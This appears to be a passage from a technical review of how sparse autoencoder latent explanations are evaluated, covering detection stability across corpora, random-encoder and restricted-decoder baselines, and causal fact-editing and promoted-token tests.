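Detection was the most stable of the four tests, yet choosing different examples from the same corpus almost completely changed which latents scored well. Averages were much more stable, and on Pythia-160M the mean detection score was between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four corpora. Gemma Scope 2's finding about frequent latents is therefore safer than a claim based on one latent's score. A single latent's score should come from several independent draws of examples.

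Low agreement between corpora is harder to interpret, because a latent for programming should behave differently on GitHub and Wikipedia. But agreement was also poor between the Pile and C4, which both contain general web text. Fuzzing was unreliable in every comparison, which weakens Heap and colleagues' main measure, although they found similar results with detection.

### Random baselines for the SAE and causal tests

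Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, restricted the SAE and left the language model intact. In one version, each decoder vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. They tested 200 latents from each SAE, using 50 active and 50 inactive sequences per latent. The restricted SAE had a mean accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal one.

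This baseline is only partly random. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any other direction, while two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder was also trained, and it alone determines which text activates a latent. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder at random values, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7. The explanation test therefore detects a random encoder but provides little information about the decoder.

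Evaluating the decoder requires testing the effects of its latents. Korznikov and colleagues used a test that edits a single fact, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that other facts about Paris stay the same. The normal SAE scored about 0.72 and the lightly restricted one 0.73, while SAEs with the decoder frozen at random directions scored between 0.57 and 0.62. The test can therefore distinguish learned directions from random ones, but it can't distinguish the lightly restricted SAE from the normal one.

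Bricken and colleagues' results with promoted tokens are more encouraging. They asked Claude to judge from a latent's explanation whether the latent should promote a given token. Median accuracy was 74% for the trained model and 50%, or chance, for the model with shuffled weights. SAE training doesn't use the weights after the layer the SAE is trained on, so agreement between a latent's explanation and its effects is evidence about the model as well as the text. Bricken and colleagues also set latents to zero or to a high value while the model ran, and the changes in its predictions fitted the explanations.

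Human labels provide another check where they exist. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs for an image model with an untrained SAE and with random activations. Scores based on matching latents to labelled concepts were clearly lower for both controls, but the untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones on another common measure.
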